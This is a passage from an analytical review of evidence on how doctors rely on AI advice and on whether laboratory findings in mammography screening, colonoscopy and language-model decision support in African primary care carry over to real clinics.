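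Doctors' behaviour may also change, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. People seem to stop searching sooner when targets are rare, and to want more evidence before reporting one.

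Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for this effect in a hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, all under invented names, to the routine work of 14 radiologists. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. The extra cases raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%.

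In the clinic, the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory, half of which showed cancer, and missed 12% of the same cancers. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, so the rarity of cancer in the clinic may not explain the whole gap. Low motivation in the clinic is unlikely to explain it, because radiologists should care more about patients who seem real than about an experiment.

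This result shows a weakness in reweighting, the usual correction for the extra cancers in laboratory tasks. Reweighting assumes that radiologists would give the same answer about each image in the laboratory and in the clinic. Here it would have predicted that they would miss 12% of the cancers in the clinic, but they missed 30%.

Laboratory comparisons between designs may apply to clinical practice better than laboratory error rates do. Evans and colleagues cite laboratory work by Gur and colleagues in which prevalence didn't affect how well radiologists could separate diseased images from healthy ones. Prevalence seems instead to change how suspicious an image must look before radiologists act on it. An experiment with many cancers might therefore correctly identify which of two displays better helps radiologists recognise cancer, even if its rates of missed cancers and false alarms don't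 match those in practice.

### Rare disease and AI advice

In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) tested a warning about AI errors at two levels of prevalence. They trained people with no medical background to find cancers pasted onto healthy mammograms. A red box marked the cancer in 60% of the images with cancer, marked the wrong place in 20% and was absent in 20%. A quarter of the healthy images also had a box. One group read that the boxes were helpful and should be used, while the other read that they were often wrong and should be ignored.

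When half of the images showed cancer, the warned group missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms when the boxes were wrong. When a tenth of the images showed cancer, the warned group still raised fewer false alarms, but the groups did not differ significantly in missed cancers. A hospital that relied on the first result might expect a warning to prevent missed cancers, when it might only reduce false alarms.

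The contrast is only suggestive, because each group had about 20 people and the reduction in missed cancers was barely significant even when cancer was common. Everyone received one instruction or the other, so some of the difference may come from encouraging people to use the boxes. The boxes were also less reliable when cancer was rarer. From the published counts, 57% of them marked a cancer when half of the images showed one, compared with 20% when a tenth did.

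Kunar's earlier experiments, in which a tenth of the images showed cancer, compared answering before seeing the AI's boxes with seeing them immediately. People missed 21% of the cancers when they answered first and 29% when they saw the boxes immediately, with no significant difference in false alarms. Answering first helped when the box was in the wrong place, but when the box was right, people who answered first missed more cancers (11%, compared with 6%).

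Participants only had to say whether there was a cancer, not where it was. Someone who accepted a box in the wrong place could get credit for finding a cancer they had never seen. But if this explained the benefit of answering first, false alarms on healthy images with a box should also have risen, and they didn't.

An experiment can also mislead participants about how common a disease is. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 46 lay people judged whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, before and after seeing an AI's advice. The researchers had trained one AI on equal numbers of cases of each disease and another mostly on cases of dengue, which it then diagnosed too often. Participants used both systems, and each system was right in exactly half of the cases they saw.

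When people's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer 55% of the time with the balanced AI but only 12% of the time with the biased one (RAIR). When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 58% of the time with the balanced AI and 75% with the biased one (RSR). The researchers suggest that people noticed the second AI's bias and stopped following its advice, even when it was right.

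People may also have been using what they knew about dengue. The instructions described it as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe, but the researchers drew the patients from a pool in which about a third had it. If dengue were that rare, a suggestion of dengue based on vague symptoms would nearly always be wrong. Someone who rejected it would be reasoning well but would get a low RAIR. This can't be the full explanation, because participants also chose dengue more often as the session with the biased AI went on, even before they saw its advice on a case.

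Researchers can solve this problem by telling participants how common each disease is among the cases they will see. Restoring real prevalence is harder, but Evans and colleagues' method offers a way. Researchers could slip cancers that an AI had missed into routine work and compare how many the radiologists find with the AI switched on and off. This would be slow, since Evans and colleagues needed nine months to get one clinical reading of each of their 100 cases. But the radiologists would be reading the thousands of healthy mammograms anyway.

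### Blame and lawsuits

In a clinic, a patient may sue a radiologist who wrongly overrules an AI, but in an experiment the radiologist usually loses nothing. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on research first published in 2025 in which mock jurors judged invented malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in the brain and the patient suffered irreversible damage. When the AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient. In a second case, the radiologist missed a lung cancer that the AI had flagged, and 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient.

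When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the brain bleed, only half of the jurors sided with the patient, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The share fell to a third when jurors learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

Radiologists therefore have more to fear from dismissing a flag than from missing something that the AI also missed. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, worries that they will order extra scans to protect themselves. If he is right, doctors in clinics will accept more flags than doctors in experiments, including more false alarms. They might also take less care over images without a flag, where jurors are more forgiving.

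But these experiments measured how jurors judge doctors, not how doctors use AI. Some evidence that blame affects how much people rely on algorithms comes from outside medicine. Albright found that bail judges were more lenient in borderline cases when an algorithm recommended leniency, perhaps because they expected less blame if the defendant then committed a crime.

Jurors also care how the radiologist used the AI. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up with 282 participants, again about a missed brain bleed. According to *Medical malpractice and AI* in Radiology Business, 75% of jurors blamed a radiologist who read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Hospitals may therefore have radiologists read scans both before and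 after the AI for legal reasons, although the second reading takes time.

Researchers can recreate some of this pressure in the laboratory, for example by telling a randomly chosen half of the doctors that a senior colleague will review every case in which they wrongly overrule the AI. If this only makes doctors accept more flags, right and wrong alike, it will change the reliance rate without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. Laboratory findings about which displays improve that ability could then still hold, even though the reliance rates would not.

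### Old scans and second readers

Radiologists normally compare a mammogram with the patient's earlier ones. *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection* reports that previous studies mostly found that this reduces false alarms without affecting how many cancers radiologists find. Seeing the patient's clinical history also made radiologists more accurate in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

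An experiment that withholds this information takes away evidence that the doctor normally has and the AI may lack. The doctor will probably correct fewer of the AI's errors, so complementarity will look harder to achieve than it is. It is less clear whether the missing history also changes how readily doctors accept advice. Doctors who know more have better grounds to overrule the AI, but most bail judges had extra information and used it badly. Researchers can easily fix this omission by providing the history, as Agarwal and colleagues did for some of their radiologists.

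Most experiments also test one doctor at a time, but in Britain two readers check each mammogram, and a further review settles any disagreement. A second reader might catch a cancer that the first missed by relying on the AI, but that depends on whether both use the same software.

The table shows the share of the AI's missed cancers that one or two readers would also miss, if each performed like the typical reader in the experiment by Taib and colleagues. It assumes that the readers make mistakes independently and that the clinic recalls a woman if either is suspicious.

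| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 29% | 61% |
| Two readers | 8% | 37% |

The AI raises the share of missed cancers by 32 percentage points for one reader and by 29 points for two readers who both use it, so adding a second reader with the same AI hardly reduces the harm. If only one of the two used the AI, the pair would miss 18% of cancers, a rise of 10 points. A single-reader experiment therefore exaggerates the danger mainly for clinics where the second reader works without AI. Real pairs would probably miss more cancers than the table suggests, because some cancers are hard for everyone to see.

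Some researchers have proposed that AI should replace the second reader. This can work only if the remaining reader looks at the AI's advice. Many experiments show the advice to everyone, so they can't measure how often doctors would choose to consult it. When Kunar let people choose, they opened the advice for only 34% of the images. Boredom may have contributed, because they had to judge 1,000 images in about two hours and gave many answers in less than a fifth of a second.

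### The same radiologists in both places

In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur and colleagues (2008) asked nine experienced radiologists to read mammograms in the laboratory, including some they had already read in the clinic. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic. They also differed less from one another there, so an experiment might exaggerate how much doctors vary.

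This seems to conflict with the finding by Evans and colleagues that radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory. Soh, Lee and colleagues point out in *Screening Mammography* (2013) that in earlier comparisons, radiologists sometimes had help in the clinic that they lacked in the laboratory, such as computer-aided diagnosis or extra images. An experiment that removes such help can make doctors look less accurate than they are in the clinic.

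Soh and colleagues therefore tried to keep the information the same. They had ten expert readers each reread 200 mammograms from their own past work, then compared the new decisions with the original reports. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, agreement was 0.72 when the readers worked in their own clinic and 0.73 when they worked in a laboratory. When another group read the same images twice under identical conditions, agreement was 0.77. The test readings therefore matched the original clinical decisions almost as closely as two readings under identical conditions matched each other.

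Agreement was lowest, at 0.69, when the readers had no earlier mammograms to consult, although a different set of five readers did this version. The room seems to matter little, since *Radiologist Self-training* found no significant difference between radiologists who read test images at a workshop and those who read them at their own clinic.

The readers also tended to find more cancers in the tests than they had in the clinic, but this may result from how Soh and colleagues chose the cases. They aimed to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten that he or she had missed. This fixed the clinical score at about 50%, and readers who had missed some of those cancers through bad luck would probably do better the second time. A set of mainly cancers that readers had caught in the clinic would have the opposite bias.

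These comparisons didn't test how radiologists respond to AI advice. If the laboratory makes radiologists 5 percentage points less accurate both with and without AI, the measured benefit of the AI is still correct. But the measurement will be wrong if the laboratory changes how radiologists use the AI. This might happen because disease is more common in the laboratory than in practice, or because radiologists aren't blamed for mistakes there.

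### The decision itself

In some experiments on AI explanations, participants predict what the AI will answer or rate how much they trust it, but don't make a decision with its help. Researchers then use the results to judge whether an explanation will help people decide. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether this method works in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*.

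Participants saw 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers either with photographs of four meals it classed as similar or with a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. Each participant who received explanations saw both kinds.

In the first experiment, 183 people learned each meal's true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people judged the meals themselves. Of these, 65 had the AI's advice with explanations, 19 had the advice alone and 18 had no AI.

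| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Deciding: trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Deciding: right when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: right when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People predicted the AI's answers equally well with either explanation, so this measure didn't show that one would better help people catch its mistakes. Trust was even more misleading, because people who made the decisions themselves trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients but were then 15 percentage points less likely to be right when it was wrong. Those who only predicted its answers preferred the explanation that showed similar meals, so a designer who followed their preference would have picked the safer explanation by luck.

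Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They think the difference comes from mental effort. Predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, and people found the ingredient lists more demanding. People making their own decision can skip the explanation and accept the advice.

A smaller study supports this account. Eleven people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction exercise. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that speaking made them think harder about the explanations. If so, thinking aloud may also make doctors in studies more careful than usual.

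The evidence covers only two explanations and one kind of question. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two explanations, so the advantage of showing similar meals would matter most where following wrong advice is especially harmful.

Buçinca and colleagues call the prediction exercise a "proxy task", but their "actual" decision task was also a laboratory task, in which online workers judged photographs with help from a simulated AI. Their results therefore support making participants decide, but do not justify rejecting lay people or artificial cases. The decision task also took little extra time, averaging ten minutes compared with seven for the prediction exercise.

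## Have laboratory findings held up in working clinics?

Laboratory findings have held up unevenly. Experiments with stored mammograms suggested that older detection software would find more cancers and cause more false alarms, but in clinics only the false alarms increased. A newer system found more cancers in a very large Swedish trial, though it did more than advise radiologists. In African clinics, language models have improved health workers' notes without clearly improving their patients' health.

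### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is an older kind of software that marks suspicious spots on an image. The FDA approved it for mammograms in 1998, and by 2002 the US government's Medicare programme was paying for it. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reports that American radiologists used CAD for 74% of mammograms in 2008.

Reader studies had given some grounds for this enthusiasm. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read mammograms from 120 women, 31 of whom had a cancer that was found only after screening had cleared them. With CAD, the radiologists detected 42% of these cancers, up from 32% without it, but they also recalled 24% of the healthy women, up from 17%.

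In the experiment, radiologists therefore raised about two extra false alarms for each extra cancer they found. The same changes would produce a much worse ratio in ordinary screening. If 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, radiologists would find 0.6 more cancers per 1,000 women screened and recall about 70 more healthy women, which is nearly 120 extra false alarms for each extra cancer.

Other reader studies found smaller gains. In *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, CAD raised sensitivity from 81% to 84% among breast specialists and from 75% to 78% among trainees.

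Even these small gains were hard to find in clinics. Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied community clinics between 1998 and 2002 and found that radiologists were less accurate overall with CAD. A 2011 study found that CAD increased recalls without improving sensitivity, and that the invasive cancers radiologists found with it were no smaller or less advanced than those found without it. A large 2015 study by Lehman and colleagues also found no gain in accuracy. None of these studies assigned CAD at random, so clinics with and without it may have differed in other ways. But a gain of 10 percentage points, as in the 2003 experiment, should still have been visible.

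The software's false marks explain much of the disappointment. In the 2003 experiment, it marked something on the mammograms of 82% of the healthy women. If 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, fewer than 1% of the marked mammograms would show cancer, even if the software marked every cancer. Radiologists who learn this from experience have good reason to dismiss the marks, including the few that are right. A mark deserved much more attention in the experiment, because a quarter of the women had cancer.

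The choice of cases also favored the software. Screening had already missed every cancer in the experiment, so the software had more room to help than it would have had with a normal mix of easy and hard cancers.

### The Swedish screening trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with about 106,000 women. Half had AI-supported screening, and the rest had the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The table includes counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

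| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that appeared in the next two years | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers, which appear after screening has cleared a woman, tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening, so preventing them is an important test of a programme. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they did.

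The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the share of known cancers that screening found, and a cancer became known only if screening found it or it appeared within the next two years (an interval cancer). Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If AI had only led screening to find those 11, sensitivity would have been 77%. The rest of the rise comes from about 65 further cancers, most of which would probably not have appeared within two years.

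Finding these cancers early may save lives, or it may mean treating some that would never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* favours the first interpretation because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive but had not spread to the lymph nodes.

The AI both advised the radiologists and determined how many of them read each mammogram. It scored each mammogram for risk, and only high-risk ones got two readers, which cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The radiologists could see the scores, and the AI marked suspicious areas on the mammograms it rated riskiest.

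Sending fewer mammograms to a second reader explains the saved work but not the extra cancers found, since no group of women got more readings than under the standard procedure. The extra detections must come from how radiologists responded to the AI's scores and marks. The marks may have pointed them to cancers they would have missed, or the radiologists may have searched more carefully when they knew a mammogram was high-risk. In the visual search experiments described earlier, people missed fewer targets when targets were common, and the AI's sorting gave radiologists a group of mammograms in which cancer was much more common than usual. The trial can't separate these explanations.

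Laboratory work also gave reason to expect harm. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, using an AI made British readers much less likely to find the cancers it had missed. In Sweden, a cancer that the AI rated as low-risk would also have only one reader instead of two.

The British and Swedish results can both be true. Suppose an AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and its failure to mark those 10 lowers radiologists' detection rate for them by 32 percentage points, as in the British experiment. Radiologists would then miss about three more cancers. If the AI also helps them find six more of the other 90, the programme still finds about three more overall. The Swedish trial measured this net effect, which includes the kind of loss measured in the British experiment. Gommers and colleagues don't report how often radiologists were wrongly reassured.

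A Korean study suggests that better software is a large part of why modern AI succeeded where CAD had failed, because the AI was used in a way closer to simple advice. A single radiologist read each mammogram, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in recalls. The study didn't randomise women, so it is weaker evidence than the Swedish trial.

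Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested AI as an independent reader. One radiologist plus AI found at least about as many cancers as the usual two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the study also tested AI as a third reader. The radiologists didn't see the AI's results while reading, but a mammogram with a high enough AI score went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI could therefore influence the radiologists only in the discussion.

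### Language models in real consultations

European regulators have cleared Prof. Valmed, a language model, for medical use, but the randomised trial described in MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) tested it on written cases rather than patients. The 82 doctors, only about a quarter of them rheumatologists, each diagnosed three cases of uncommon diseases. Those who used Prof. Valmed took an average of 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for those who used their normal resources. The two groups were right about equally often (33% and 35%).

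Doctors in the AI group were right in 22% of cases before they consulted the model and 33% afterwards. The model alone was also right 33% of the time, so it was of little extra help to doctors who could look things up. Without the control group, the researchers might have credited the model with a gain of 11 percentage points that doctors could also get from their usual sources.

The time saved in laboratory studies may not carry over to clinics either, because doctors there have to talk to and examine patients, not just read a case summary. In a Kenyan trial with real patients, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without a language model.

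That trial is one of the few to measure both how clinicians responded to AI advice and what happened to their patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without GPT-4o (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Those with GPT-4o automatically received feedback on what they entered in a patient's record.

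Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the 4,654 in the other group. But the groups were spread unevenly over 16 clinics. One clinic had 585 patients without AI and only 90 with it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that AI prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of uncertainty from 13 fewer failures to one more.

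Expert reviewers of the Kenyan notes found better diagnoses and treatment plans with AI, as one would expect from trials with written cases. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with AI, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But clinicians did not clearly improve at prescribing antibiotics or diagnosing high blood pressure.

One reason may be that clinicians didn't use much of the advice. Agweyu and colleagues examined 1,000 red alerts, which the model issued when it classified something in the record as wrong or harmful. An expert panel rated 92% of the alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 28% of cases.

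The 20% is similar to a switch rate because the clinician had already recorded a decision that the model disputed. The radiologists who looked for prostate cancer also switched in about a fifth of disagreements. The match is partly luck, since counting partial adherence would raise the Kenyan figure to 77%. Still, the match suggests that clinicians reject good advice even when a real patient could benefit, and not only in experiments with nothing at stake.

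Low uptake may not fully explain the patients' results. Treatment rarely failed in either group, which left little room for improvement. GPT-4o is also much weaker than current models, so a newer model might do better.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied real patients in Nigeria but, as in a laboratory experiment, recorded health workers' answers before showing them AI advice. At two clinics, 21 community health workers drafted care plans for 660 patients, then received a language model's feedback and could revise their plans. A physician examined and treated each patient separately, so the health workers' plans did not affect anyone's care. The physician then rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

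The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and said the model helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. The physicians saw much less benefit. The share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell from 38% to 36%, diagnoses didn't improve, and the number of tests unlikely to be useful rose slightly.

For 59 patients, other doctors who had only the written records judged that the AI had reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had met the same patients saw a drop of 4 points, which could be due to chance. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure. The outside doctors may have understood the long-term risks better, or the physicians may have known that some patients were unlikely to benefit from more treatment. Either way, the disagreement is a reason for caution about the improved notes in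 Kenya and about trials in which graders see only written answers.

The recorded first plans also show how well the health workers chose among the model's suggestions. The model made 3.8 suggestions per patient. By GPT-5's classification, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had an unclear effect. The table, calculated from the published averages, shows how many the health workers followed.

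| Suggestions about | Closer to the physician's plan | Further from it |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice for the patient | 34% | 11% |
| Anything, including history and examination | 37% | 34% |

Across all suggestions (bottom row), health workers seemed hardly able to tell good from bad, like the lay people who judged hotel reviews, but they did noticeably better on prescriptions and on advice for the patient. The overall gap is small partly because they followed few of the suggestions about the patient's history and examination, most of which would have brought the plan closer to the physician's. These figures treat the physician's plan as correct, which it won't always have been.

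The laboratory tests provide a more objective check. The model's feedback led health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia, of which only one (4%) was positive, compared with 11% when the researchers screened adults with relevant symptoms. Testing the model alone would not reveal mistakes in how health workers respond to its advice. In one case, the model advised a health worker to make sure a malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

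Some of the model's bad suggestions came from incomplete information. When Abaluck and colleagues reran the model with the physician's description of each patient's symptoms instead of the health worker's, its suggestions about tests improved. But it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's. Experiments with written cases mostly don't show the effect of incomplete information.

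### Loss of skill

A one-session experiment can't show how months of AI use affect doctors who then have to work without it. In Vicente and Matute's made-up tissue task, people repeated an AI's mistakes later in the same session, after they lost its help. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for a longer-term effect at four Polish clinics.

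In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the clinics that Budzyń and colleagues studied began using AI on some days to mark possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before this change with those done on days without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after.

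The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to depend on the AI and were less focused and motivated without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. If dependence is the cause, the problem is closer to a bad habit than a lost skill, and might be easier to reverse.

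The main objection is that something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the patients probably differed in other ways. Zhou also points out that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

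On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the original 28.4%, although after adjustment the difference could be due to chance. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the AI may have made up for only half of what the doctors had lost. A comparison with clinics that never introduced AI could have helped distinguish these explanations, but the study included no such clinics.

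The drop was also concentrated among a few doctors. Detection fell by 15 percentage points among the five female doctors and by 3 points among the 14 male doctors, so the women accounted for about two-thirds of the drop. Detection fell most at clinics that had started with high rates, which would be expected if those rates had been high partly by luck. Advanced adenomas matter more for patients, and the number found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

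If the effect is real, trials in which the same doctors work with and without AI can overstate how much AI helps. In the second period alone, AI seemed to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but detection had been higher before the clinics had AI. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. Dependence on AI could explain part of that gain only if the doctors in the unassisted groups had already been using AI, which Zhou says would have to be checked trial by trial.

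Stanford, Zhou's hospital, tried AI in routine practice for three months and found no gain. Detection was 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without it, and the hospital stopped using the system. This looks like another benefit that disappeared outside formal trials, but the study was too small to tell, since its range of uncertainty includes an effect as large as the average in the 44 trials.

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials. Clinics could, for example, start using AI at randomly chosen times, while researchers track detection on days without AI. Agweyu and colleagues raise the same worry about language models in primary care, but their trial wasn't designed to test it.

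### Measuring reliance and outcomes together

Few of these studies measured both clinicians' reliance on AI and patients' health. The Swedish trial followed women for two years but didn't show how often radiologists accepted the AI's marks. The Nigerian study recorded how health workers used each suggestion, but no patient received the plans they made. The Kenyan trial measured both, but it didn't report whether patients did better when clinicians followed the alerts.

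Unless a trial records how often clinicians follow the AI's advice, a disappointing result is hard to interpret, because the advice may have been useless or clinicians may have ignored it. Low reliance also makes a benefit harder to detect. Suppose treatment fails for 2% of patients, and the AI's advice would prevent a fifth of those failures if clinicians always followed it. A trial would need about 17,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. If clinicians follow the advice only a fifth of the time, the failure rate falls from 2% to 1.92%, and the trial would need about 470,000 patients in each group, whereas the Kenyan trial had fewer than 5,000.

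Comparing patients whose clinicians followed the advice with those whose clinicians didn't would need fewer patients, but it could mislead. Clinicians may take an alert more seriously when the patient looks very ill, which would make following the advice seem harmful. It would be better to run the AI on every patient's record but show its alerts to only half of the clinicians, chosen at random. Researchers could then compare only the patients in each group whose records triggered an alert. This would leave out the many visits without an alert, and the clinicians' responses to the alerts would show how much of the advice they had used.
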